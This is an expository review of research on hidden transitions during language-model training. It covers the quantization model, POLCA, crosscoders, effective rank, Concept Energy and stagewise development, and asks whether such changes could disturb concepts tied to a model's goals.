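Researchers can test Gwern's guess that a smooth loss curve is a sum of "stacked sigmoids" by splitting the curve into parts. They can compute the loss for each token separately, group the tokens that improve at the same time, and divide one token's improvement among different movements of the weights. In small language models, this work has revealed changes that the average loss does not show. It is less clear how sudden these changes are, or whether they disturb the concepts a model already has.

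### A power law made of separate skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assumed that a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful ones first. They also assumed that the usefulness of quanta follows a power law, so that the kth quantum helps on a share of tokens

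pₖ = 1/(Zkᵅ⁺¹),

where α is a positive constant and Z makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose each token depends on only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the token's loss from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta still has the higher loss on all the tokens that need a later one, so its average loss is

L = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + (b − a)/(αZnᵅ).

The last step replaces the sum with an integral. The excess loss, meaning the loss above the floor a, is a power law in n, even though each quantum is learned all at once. If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the excess loss falls as the size to the power −α. If rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn, the excess loss falls as S to the power −α/(α + 1), where S is the number of training steps.

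Individual steps soon become too small to see. After a network has learned n quanta, learning one more removes about α/n of the remaining excess loss. With α = 0.4, that is about 4 percent after 10 quanta and 0.04 percent after 1,000. Under this model, there can be many small sudden changes but, as with any average, no hidden general change unless the network learns many quanta at once.

Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure from 500 versions of the sparse parity problem, some much more common than others. A network's loss on each version stayed level and then dropped, while its average loss across all versions fell smoothly. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured this contrast in a similar experiment with 64 parity tasks. The drop in average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop on the median task.

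But a power law is not evidence that skills arrive suddenly. Suppose instead that the excess loss on each skill shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to how often the skill is useful:

L − a = (b − a)(p₁e^(−cp₁S) + p₂e^(−cp₂S) + …),

where c is a constant. This sum also falls as S to the power −α/(α + 1). Yet each skill now improves gradually, taking about 22 times as long to complete 90 percent of its improvement as to complete the first 10 percent. The average loss has the same exponent in both cases, so only the losses on individual tokens or skills can tell them apart.

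### The loss on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion weights (not counting embeddings). Except for the largest model, the average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, so a model ten times larger has a loss about 17 percent lower.

The most common loss on a single token was close to zero. Such tokens added little to the average, which came mostly from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), meaning the model gave them a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000. The average loss therefore mainly measures how badly a model predicts the hard tokens, and barely reflects changes in how it handles the easy ones.

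The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues borrowed terms from genetics for this difference, calling a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. For example, to predict the next word in a physics lecture, a model may need to know grammar, the topic and a particular formula, and learning each of these can lower the loss separately.

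Minniti and colleagues showed this in a case where they knew the parts. Each of 32 tasks combined two parities, one private to the task and one shared by all the tasks, and the answer was "false" only if both parities were 1. A network that knows neither parity can do no better than a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it knows the private parity, it can be sure of the answer half the time and has to guess otherwise, for an average loss of 0.5 bits. On the task they highlighted, the loss leveled off near 0.5 bits, then fell again when the network learned the shared parity. With dozens of parts instead of two, the separate drops would look like a smooth decline.

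Polygenic tokens make the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can explain any smooth curve by assuming enough quanta. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they acknowledged that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The sharp drops are not conclusive evidence for the hypothesis either, because each model size had only one training run, and among 10 million tokens, the loss on some will seem to drop sharply by chance.

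They also tried to find the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those whose losses would respond to similar changes in the weights. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank roughly as a power law. The exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and the predicted value was −1.08. This is weak support because most groups consisted of predictions of a single token, and the frequencies of English words follow a power law with an exponent near −1 anyway. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) notes that the quanta found in this way often do not correspond to skills that people can interpret.

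Repeated training runs give better evidence that sudden changes on single tokens are not just noise. For *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023), Chang, Tu and Bergen trained five copies of a model with 124 million weights, each with different starting weights and a different order of data. They measured the loss on one million tokens at 222 checkpoints. The loss on many single tokens rose or fell suddenly while the average fell smoothly, and the same token often had similar peaks and dips in all five runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. Part of this similarity arises only because some tokens are always easier than others. Chang and colleagues also compared smoothed curves, so the 99.93 percent result does not show how sharp the changes were.

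### POLCA: dividing one token's improvement

If predicting a token depends on several skills, its loss curve combines the effects of learning each one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate these effects with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It treats a network's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training moves this point along a path, and POLCA splits each movement into components along different directions.

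POLCA first chooses the directions. At a series of checkpoints, it computes the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights change. The Hessian's top eigenvector is the direction in which that slope changes fastest. POLCA removes any overlap between this direction and those already on its list, then adds what remains. Some of the directions mainly capture weights swinging back and forth, so Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded any along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.

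POLCA then credits each direction with part of the change in each token's loss. If the weights move a distance m along a direction, and the token's loss has slope g and curvature λ in that direction, the credit is

gm + λm²/2.

For example, with a slope of −3 nats per unit, a curvature of 10 and a movement of 0.1, the change attributed to the direction is −0.3 + 0.05 = −0.25 nats. Adding up these changes over time gives every token a separate loss curve for each direction.

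Next, POLCA groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes, separately for each direction. It leaves out tokens whose loss rises along that direction and tokens that fit no group. The same token can belong to different groups in different directions, so POLCA can in principle separate the skills needed to predict a polygenic token.

Finally, it looks for breakthroughs. For each curve f, it finds the step t with the largest value of

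[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

which is where the curve bends upward most sharply. In the addition experiment below, Δ was 100 steps. A group has a "hidden breakthrough" if this point comes, on average, after the ordinary loss has levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the point as the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling curve the formula picks out the end of a drop, where the curve flattens.

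### Carrying the one

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. They knew it needed two kinds of skill, handling each digit position and carrying a 1 when the digits to the right added up to 10 or more. They grouped 5,000 output digits by their loss curves and checked how many in each group involved a carry.

The ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. In the best group, 51.4 percent of the digits involved a carry, which is about what chance would give, since about 45 percent of tens digits and 50 percent of hundreds digits receive one when the numbers are random. With POLCA, the best group reached 97.3 percent. The average loss levelled off around step 1,000 of 10,000. After that point, 35.5 percent of POLCA's groups had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none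 from the ordinary loss.

They also tried other ways to divide the loss, including an older method that credits single weights instead of directions:

| How the loss was divided | Carries in the best group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 51.4% | 0% |
| By single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with the checkpoints shuffled | 85.6% | 30.4% |
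| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

Random directions separated the carries nearly as well as the carefully chosen ones, although their best group captured fewer carries. The grouping therefore reflects something real about the task and depends little on the choice of directions. Luck cannot explain a group of at least 150 digits in which nearly all involve a carry, even though Kangaslahti and colleagues could search many directions for the best group.

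The hidden breakthroughs, however, nearly disappear with random directions. A random direction may blend many small movements together and blur changes that the Hessian's directions keep apart. But noise could also explain the difference, because the loss swings most easily in the Hessian's directions, and the definition of a breakthrough does not require a drop of any particular size or steepness. Even a gentle curve has a sharpest bend, and if the curve were pure noise, that bend would fall at a random step, on average around step 5,000, and would count as late. The filter for swinging directions reduces this problem but does not rule it out.

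Any smooth curve can be split into two abrupt ones, a sudden step and whatever remains after subtracting it. Finding abrupt parts is therefore informative only if the parts mean something independently of the curves. In the addition model, the carry labels give them that meaning. Even there, the ordinary loss on the carry digits changed more smoothly than the part that POLCA attributed to one direction. The network's answers may never have changed abruptly, even if its weights moved quickly in that direction.

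### Hidden breakthroughs in English

In the second test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow a punctuation mark. One group was mostly the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction changed suddenly while its ordinary loss fell smoothly. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss instead, they found breakthroughs only very early in training.

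In another direction, the losses on two groups tended to move in opposite ways, so an average over both would have hidden some of the movement. One group contained appositives, phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar phrases that don't rename the noun, such as items in a list. The network may have been adjusting how it distinguishes the two constructions, which look alike after the first comma.

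This test is less conclusive than the one on addition. Kangaslahti and colleagues labelled the groups by part of speech and then refined the labels by hand, so they could mainly find grammatical patterns. They reported comparisons with random directions only for addition. They also measured the loss only every 200 steps, which makes a change that lasts 10 steps look the same as one that lasts 150. To apply POLCA to a large model, developers would need many closely spaced checkpoints and probably a way to choose directions that takes less compute.

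### When grammar generalizes

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* found a burst of grammar learning that was visible in BERT's loss curve. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found grammatical abilities that improved at different times while the loss fell smoothly. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested the models on pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability.

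For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues picked out the phrase that determines which sentence is correct, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", and checked whether either version had appeared word for word in the training text. The main model, with 60 million weights, reached 80 percent accuracy on pairs with familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the other pairs. They compared this lag with grokking.

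To check that all-or-nothing scoring had not created the pattern, they also measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the wrong one. The table shows the margin, with accuracy in brackets, for three of the five kinds of grammar they studied. "Verb" stands for pairs such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". "There" stands for pairs such as "There is soon to be a cat existing" and "There is willing to be a cat existing".

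| Step | Training loss (nats) | "This sketch" | Verb | "There" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.78 | −2.34 (17%) | −0.26 (51%) | +1.73 (64%) |
| 400 | 5.59 | −0.82 (44%) | +0.60 (64%) | +1.21 (54%) |
| 600 | 4.91 | +0.57 (72%) | +1.89 (82%) | +1.77 (60%) |
| 2,000 | 4.00 | +3.12 (90%) | +2.63 (90%) | +4.03 (82%) |

The training loss does not show which ability is improving at a given point. At step 600, the model had largely learned to make verbs agree with their subjects but had made almost no progress on "there". The continuous margin confirms these differences in timing.

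The improvements were not very sudden, though. The margin for "this sketch" rose by 2.9 between steps 200 and 600 and by another 2.6 in the rest of the run. The average loss also fell steeply over those 400 steps, by almost 1.9 nats, so these abilities did not develop while the loss curve was flat. Muckatira and colleagues also chose kinds of grammar for which they could measure a transition. Of 67 sets of sentence pairs, six met their criteria, and they dropped one of those because it showed no lag between familiar and unfamiliar phrases.

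Word frequency could explain the lag more simply than a switch from memorized phrases to a general rule. A phrase is more likely to appear in the training text if its words are common, and Chang and colleagues found that models learn common words earlier. Muckatira and colleagues compared their results with random splits of the same pairs, which rules out an effect of group size but not of word frequency.

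### New concepts or reorganized ones

If the quantization model were literally true, hidden breakthroughs would pose little danger to an AI's goals. A network would gain new quanta and keep all its old ones, so a goal that referred to an old concept would still refer to it. Learning to carry seems to fit this model, since it gives a network a better way to calculate the hundreds digit without changing what that digit is. Similarly, learning that "this" takes a singular noun doesn't change the meaning of "sketch". In Muckatira and colleagues' models, the attention changes that accompanied each kind of grammar were largest in a few heads, and those heads differed from one kind to another. This looks more like separate additions than a general reorganization.

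Some findings do not fit the idea that training only adds to what a model has learned. Chang and colleagues saw the loss on some tokens rise over long stretches of training, which they described as forgetting. At step 200, Muckatira and colleagues' model chose the right noun after "this" only 17 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. It must have been following a misleading cue, which later training overrode. Neither result shows that a model lost a concept, because a model can also get worse at predicting a token by relying too much on a new cue.

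Two networks may also learn the same skills but connect them differently. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on pairs of tasks in which the answer to one could serve as a step toward the other. When both tasks came up about equally often, the networks usually learned the simpler one first, and their loss curves were consistent with their building the second skill on it. When the more complex task was five times as common, they mostly learned it first, apparently without using the simpler one as a step.

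Michaud and colleagues suggested that larger networks might learn entirely different things from smaller ones, rather than adding quanta to the same list. Dividing the loss more finely cannot show which happens, because a new concept can lower the loss on the same tokens by the same amount whether it joins the old one or replaces it. Researchers would have to pick a concept that the model learned early, find its representation, and check whether the model still uses it after the breakthrough.

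## Language models examined at successive training checkpoints

A probe trained on an earlier checkpoint can fail on a later one if training has moved the concept to a different pattern of activations, so it is hard to check whether the model still uses the concept. Researchers have built several methods to work around this problem and have applied them mostly to Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. A Pythia run lasts 143,000 steps and uses about 2 million tokens per step.

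### Features that appear and fade

A crosscoder is a small network that learns a single dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. Researchers run the same text through each checkpoint and record the activations in one layer. From all of these together, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint c separately:

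x̂_c = W_c f + b_c.

Each column of W_c is the pattern that one feature has at checkpoint c, and b_c is a constant. A feature can have different patterns at two checkpoints and still count as the same feature. If its column is close to zero at a checkpoint, the feature is nearly absent there.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used crosscoders to study how three models, each with about a billion weights, learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much a model's preference for the right verb would change if they set a feature to zero. They divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total across all the checkpoints they compared.

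Pythia-1B rose from chance to more than 90 percent accuracy between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Its accuracy then stayed about level until the end of the run at 286 billion, but its features kept changing. Many early features were narrow, such as a detector for the word fragment "ans" (as in "vans") and another for the singular noun "woman". A detector for compound nouns had nearly all of its effect on agreement at 4 billion tokens (a share of 1.00) and almost none at 1 billion or 286 billion. By the end, the important features included detectors for prepositions and for nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions". Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered at only one of these checkpoints.

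So a model can replace some of the features behind an ability while its score on that ability stays flat. The model may not have lost any concepts, though, because the shares measure only a feature's effect on verb agreement, and a feature that stops helping with verbs may still be used for something else. The crosscoders also compared at most three checkpoints at a time. Nearly 99 percent of Pythia's training falls between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, and the features could have changed at any speed in that gap. Bayazit and colleagues warn that the choice of checkpoints can affect the conclusions.

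The results for BLOOM, a multilingual model, look more like a change in how concepts relate to one another. After 6 billion tokens, BLOOM had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. Later it had more features that worked across languages, including one for the concept of a boss ("chief", "jefe", "chefe"). For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the languages' most important features dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its earlier level by 341 billion. Accuracy was about the same at both points. If a goal were tied to an English-only concept that later merged with its counterparts in other languages, the merged concept would be an obvious successor, though it would cover more cases.

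Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also used crosscoders to track features. They found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, and that more complex ones emerge later. This is some of the best evidence for a broad change because it involves most of the features the crosscoder learned, though features that begin to form together can still take a long time to finish forming.

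### An output layer that lags behind

A model can represent something before it can say it. Its score for a token is h·w, where h stands for the final activations and w for that token's list of weights in the output layer. Both change during training, and the change in the score is

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

When a model starts to give the right answer, the answer alone therefore does not show whether its representation improved, its output layer improved, or both changed together.

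*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured what a model represents separately from what it outputs, using prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" and not "is". At training step 512, a probe could classify the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's activations, but the model still chose between the two verbs at chance level. A test of the model's answers, even with a continuous score, would have given too late a date for when it began to represent this distinction.

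They also swapped output layers between checkpoints. When they applied the output layer from step 1,000 to Pythia-1B's activations from step 256, the loss fell by 1.50 nats, so the old output layer had failed to use much of what the model represented. For activations from step 512, the loss fell by only 0.15 nats. Later in training, each checkpoint's activations worked best with its own output layer or that of a neighbouring checkpoint.

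To find out when the output layer changes most, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights and combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints. In all three Pythia models they examined, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. When they shifted the six measures in time at random, a peak this strong appeared about once in 200 tries for the two smaller models and once in 25 for the largest. In Pythia-160M, the weights also came to reflect broad kinds of words, such as nouns for animals. A probe could identify all 35 kinds by step 1,000, less than one percent of the way through training, and for 33 of them it improved most between steps 128 and 1,000.

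The burst could partly reflect larger adjustments to the weights. Developers usually begin training with very small adjustments and increase their size over a warmup period. Pythia's warmup ends at step 1,430, inside the window where the output layer changes most.

He and colleagues tested this by training a 31-million-weight model several times. The output layer's features typically peaked at step 64, and halving the warmup did not change this. Making the output layer's own adjustments four times as large moved the peak to step 32, and making them a quarter as large moved it to step 128. The final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

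The warmup test is weak, however. If the adjustments grow at a steady rate during warmup, halving the warmup doubles the early ones. A fourfold change moved the peak by only one checkpoint, so a twofold change might move it by half a checkpoint, too small a shift to see. The peaks also came long before either warmup ended, so they provide little evidence about what the end of warmup does in a larger model.

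The evidence for a sudden change is weaker in OLMo-2-7B. Its output layer changed most between 1 and 3 percent of the way through its main training phase, but random shifts produced an equally strong peak about one time in eight. Most of its features emerged late, and their total strength grew through most of training.

### Three phases under a falling loss

The last two instruments follow individual features. A coarser one measures how many directions a model's activations use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran 15,000 passages through each checkpoint and recorded the final activations at the last token. They then found the principal axes, the directions along which these activations vary most, and calculated the share pᵢ of the total variance along each one. From these shares they computed an effective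 rank:

R = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If the activations vary equally along four axes and not at all along the others, R is 4. If one axis has 70 percent of the variance and three others have 10 percent each, R is about 2.6.

In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights, and in two sizes of OLMo-2, the effective rank collapsed during warmup, grew by a factor of two or three, and then shrank again as the activations concentrated along their main axes. The loss fell almost steadily throughout. In OLMo-2-7B, the effective rank seemed to go through further expansions and contractions late in pretraining.

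The phases coincided with changes in behaviour. While the rank expanded, the Pythia models' predictions increasingly resembled the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. The resemblance peaked near the end of the expansion and then levelled off. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came in a steep rise during the contraction. Scores on a multiple-choice science test improved throughout.

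These results contradict a strong form of the smooth-scaling reply, which holds that a steady fall in loss means steady change inside the model. The effective rank reversed direction twice, and the loss curve showed neither reversal. But the expansion and contraction were long, so a developer who saved checkpoints regularly would see them in progress.

Effective rank also doesn't measure which concepts a model has. Rotating all the activations leaves it unchanged, and a model could in principle exchange one set of concepts for another of the same size without affecting it. Li and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model that only sorted inputs into classes. This required only that some classes be more common than others and that there be more classes than dimensions. The model separated the common classes first, then fitted the rare ones into directions it was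 already using. Ordinary language has the same two properties, so a reversal in effective rank need not involve a new world model.

### When training pushes on a concept

Probes show that a model represents a concept, but not whether training is still changing that representation. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, the features changed long after accuracy levelled off, which suggests that training can keep changing a representation after the model has formed it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of this continued change, called Concept Energy, in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*.

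It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. A linear probe for a concept picks out k of the d dimensions of the activations. If π is the share of the squared gradient that lies in those k dimensions, then

engagement = log₂[π ÷ (k/d)].

The score is zero when the loss is no more sensitive to the concept's directions than to random ones. Concept Energy is this score minus the score for a control probe, which is trained on labels that the researchers assigned to words at random. Suppose each probe uses 8 of 1,024 dimensions. Eight random dimensions would account for 1/128 of the squared gradient on average. If the real probe's dimensions account for 1/16 and the control probe's for 1/64, their scores are 3 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

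Wang and colleagues measured 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. The concepts included parts of speech, names, grammatical relations and the frequencies of words and short phrases. They compared the first clear peak in each concept's Concept Energy with the point when its probe score rose fastest. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and for 9 in the larger one. Probe scores for these concepts mostly rose and then stayed up, so the peak would be a useful early signal.

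The result depends on how the event is defined, though. If the event is the highest peak instead of the first, it precedes the fastest improvement for 8 concepts in the smaller model and 7 in the larger. If it is the point where half of the total positive Concept Energy has accumulated, it does so for only 4 concepts in each model.

For some concepts, the order of the fastest improvement and the peak in Concept Energy could also reverse if training time were measured on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one. Wang and colleagues measured the speed of improvement per unit of log training time, so a gain of 0.1 between steps 64 and 128 counts the same as a gain of 0.1 between steps 64,000 and 128,000, although the first is a thousand times as fast per step. On a linear axis, the fastest improvement would move earlier or stay where it is, while the peak in Concept Energy would not move.

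A more robust finding is that about 45 percent of the curves for individual layers had more than one peak. The loss sometimes became sensitive to a concept again long after a probe could first read it. Training may have been reinforcing or revising the concept, or the model may have been relying more on the concept's directions. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a concept.

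They also studied verb agreement in Pythia-410M. The probe improved fastest around step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about the same time, but the model's own choice of verbs improved fastest around step 1,400. This fits the lag that He and colleagues found in the output layer. These step numbers are approximate because the number of steps roughly doubled from one checkpoint to the next.

### Stages, or overlapping S-curves

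All of these methods except effective rank require researchers to choose a task or concept, or to interpret a long list of features. The learning coefficient λ from singular learning theory offers a way to look for change without doing so. Researchers estimate this measure of a network's complexity by sampling other weight settings near the current one:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − current loss),

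where n is the number of data points and β is a constant that controls how strongly the sampling favours low losses. The usual definition of λ does not apply in the middle of training, but the estimates are stable if the samples stay close enough to the current weights.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the λ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model and found them for the first four stages. The last two columns of this table show how much space each of those four stages would take on a plot of the first 17,000 steps, with the log axis starting at step 1.

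| Steps | Main change | Ordinary axis | Log axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow another | 5% | 70% |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases and starts to use word position | 33% | 20% |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token | 12% | 3% |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads | 50% | 7% |

The early stages resemble the statistical learning phase that *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* describes as coming before a feature learning phase. In the third stage, λ fell, so the model seems to have become simpler while learning something new. Hoogland and colleagues note that current theories do not explain this.

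*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, an abstract by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues on the same line of work, describes the stages as "discrete". Sceptics object that the stages are only roughly discrete. Some abilities cannot help until others are in place, and this alone would produce a series of S-shaped curves. For example, a model cannot learn three-token phrases before it can use word position, and an induction head needs a previous-token head to read from. On this view, the boundaries between stages reflect only the order in which parts of the model become useful.

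Hoogland and colleagues' own measurements give the objection some support. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together in the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed. The previous-token heads then kept strengthening through the third and fourth stages. The process took more than 60 percent of the first 17,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual.

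*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes another experiment that supports gradual change. In a controlled setting, many attention heads slowly developed behaviour like that of induction heads, and their contributions largely added up. The total changed sharply even though no single head did. The quantization model has the opposite pattern, in which the parts change abruptly and the total changes smoothly. A sharp curve at one level therefore does not show whether the components below it changed sharply or gradually.

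### Number concepts that grow smoothly

The clearest case of gradual growth in pretraining is in how a model represents numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained a transformer with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text and studied the vectors it used for the numbers 0 to 999. They looked for patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and trained linear probes to find the remainder when a number is divided by each of these. A probe on the finished model's vectors found the remainder for 10, which is the number's last digit, about 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

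The strength of the patterns and the accuracy of the probes both increased smoothly through training. In grokking, however, similar periodic representations of numbers support a late jump in performance. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers of the same size only on three-digit addition, repeating about 500,000 problems roughly 1,000 times. With one standard optimizer, one model grokked, while another that differed only in its random seed never learned to solve new problems. The contrast suggests that sudden changes can come from repeated training on a narrow task and are not a necessary part of learning about numbers.

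One likely reason for the smoothness is that web text offers many partial clues. When Fu and colleagues swapped the number sequences of different passages, so that numbers no longer matched the surrounding words, the probe for the last digit did much worse but still beat chance. Limiting each passage to a single number also reduced the probe's performance but didn't eliminate it. A model could therefore improve its number vectors a little from each kind of clue without first learning a complete mechanism. Concepts such as harm or consent also appear in text in many different ways, so a model's representations of them might develop gradually too.

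Even these smooth curves are averages over many numbers, so the vectors for individual numbers could have moved into place quickly at different times, as in Gwern's account of smooth loss curves. Fu and colleagues also show that measuring the repeating patterns can easily mislead. The patterns appeared even in the raw frequencies of numbers in the training text. An older type of network had stronger patterns than the transformer, but probes could not read the last digit from its vectors.

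### Log axes and missing checkpoints

The window in which Pythia's output layer reorganizes takes up about 10 percent of a log axis that starts at step 1, but less than 1 percent of a linear one. Sceptics about discrete stages point out that known transitions of this kind seem to fill a sizeable share of log training time, perhaps 5 percent or more. In a run of 143,000 steps, moving 5 percent along the log axis multiplies the step count by about 1.8. If the pattern held throughout training, a transition that began at step 500 would last about 400 steps, while one that began at step 50,000 would last about 40,000, leaving plenty of time for monitoring checks. Nobody has established that late transitions follow this pattern, however, because most of the known examples are early.

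Sudden changes late in training are hard to find because of how checkpoints are spaced. In the Concept Energy study, the step count approximately doubled between checkpoints, so one gap near the end covered almost half of the run. If a model lost a concept and relearned it within that gap, the measurements would miss both events. A permanent reorganization of a concept would appear as a difference between the two checkpoints, but there would be no way to determine whether it took 100 steps or 60,000.

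He and colleagues classed 24 percent of the features in the main dictionary they fitted to Pythia-1B's output layer as peaking early and then fading. When they left out all checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02 percent. The apparent turnover came almost entirely from the first 0.2 percent of training, when the weights were still close to random.

Researchers could reduce the problem by saving checkpoints often throughout a run, or by saving more whenever a measure that takes little compute began to change. The learning coefficient, λ, is a candidate, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers have so far matched changes in λ to known events only after training had finished. No one has yet used it to predict a transition.

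### Before and after value training

If most reorganization happens early, it may not threaten an AI's goals, because developers usually train a model's values after pretraining. These are the approximate dates of changes in the models above, along with one from *Basic facts about language models during training*, a forum post that describes a relatively sudden change in the distribution of Pythia's attention weights:

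| Change | When | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Most peaks in Concept Energy for grammar and meaning (Pythia-1B) | Steps 64–1,000 | 0.04–0.7% |
| Verb agreement becomes accurate (Pythia-1B) | 128 million–4 billion tokens | 0.04–1.4% |
| Output layer changes most (Pythia) | Steps 512–1,600 | 0.4–1.1% |
| Output layer changes most (OLMo-2-7B, uncertain) | Steps 9,000–28,000 | 1–3% |
| Attention weights change distribution (Pythia) | Around step 20,000 | 14% |

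Most of these changes fall in the first 3 percent of training. This supports a different version of the smooth-scaling reply, in which sudden reorganization occurs but ends before the model has any goals to lose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes related experiments in which researchers copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies with different random noise. Copies made early could end up with solutions separated by a barrier of high loss, while copies made later tended to reach solutions with no such barrier on the straight line between them. Early training therefore seems to determine much of what follows.

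But the evidence is skewed toward early changes, because researchers have studied early training most closely and tested concepts that models learn early. According to the same review, models acquire linguistic knowledge quickly, while factual and common-sense knowledge builds up slowly and reasoning stays weak throughout pretraining. When a model learns verb agreement is therefore a poor guide to when its concept of a promise or a threat stops changing. The exception in the table, at 14 percent, concerns only the statistical distribution of the weights, and nobody has shown that it changed any concepts.

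Internal change also continues after the early burst. OLMo-1B's accuracy on verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until the end of the run at 3 trillion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that some induction heads later become heads that represent which task a set of examples calls for. In other cases, the components that carry out a method change while the method stays the same. A goal that depended on the method would survive this, but a probe attached to the original components might fail.

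The original worry was about capability training that follows value training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, through this sequence. The rank rose steadily while the model learned from example answers and comparisons between answers, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

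After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on problems from a mathematics competition, the model solved more problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. A large number of attempts reveals methods that a model rarely uses. If a method succeeds on 1 percent of attempts, it has about a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 256. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model rely more on some of its existing methods and less on others, which is some evidence against a wholesale change of concepts.

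But a falling effective rank could mean that the model kept its concepts and used them more selectively, or that it lost distinctions that the mathematics training did not reward. Li and colleagues did not check whether the model kept the concepts it had learned in preference training. A longer run of reinforcement learning on more varied tasks might also have different effects, especially if it taught the model methods it had never used before.

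Changes late in training tend to be slow, but switching to new data or a new objective could speed them up. In Elhady and colleagues' experiment, for example, the damage to Llama 2 occurred within its first few steps of training on only Basque text. The number of steps since the switch may therefore matter more than the number since the start of pretraining. Developers would need closely spaced checkpoints at the start of each new stage to see a change like this.

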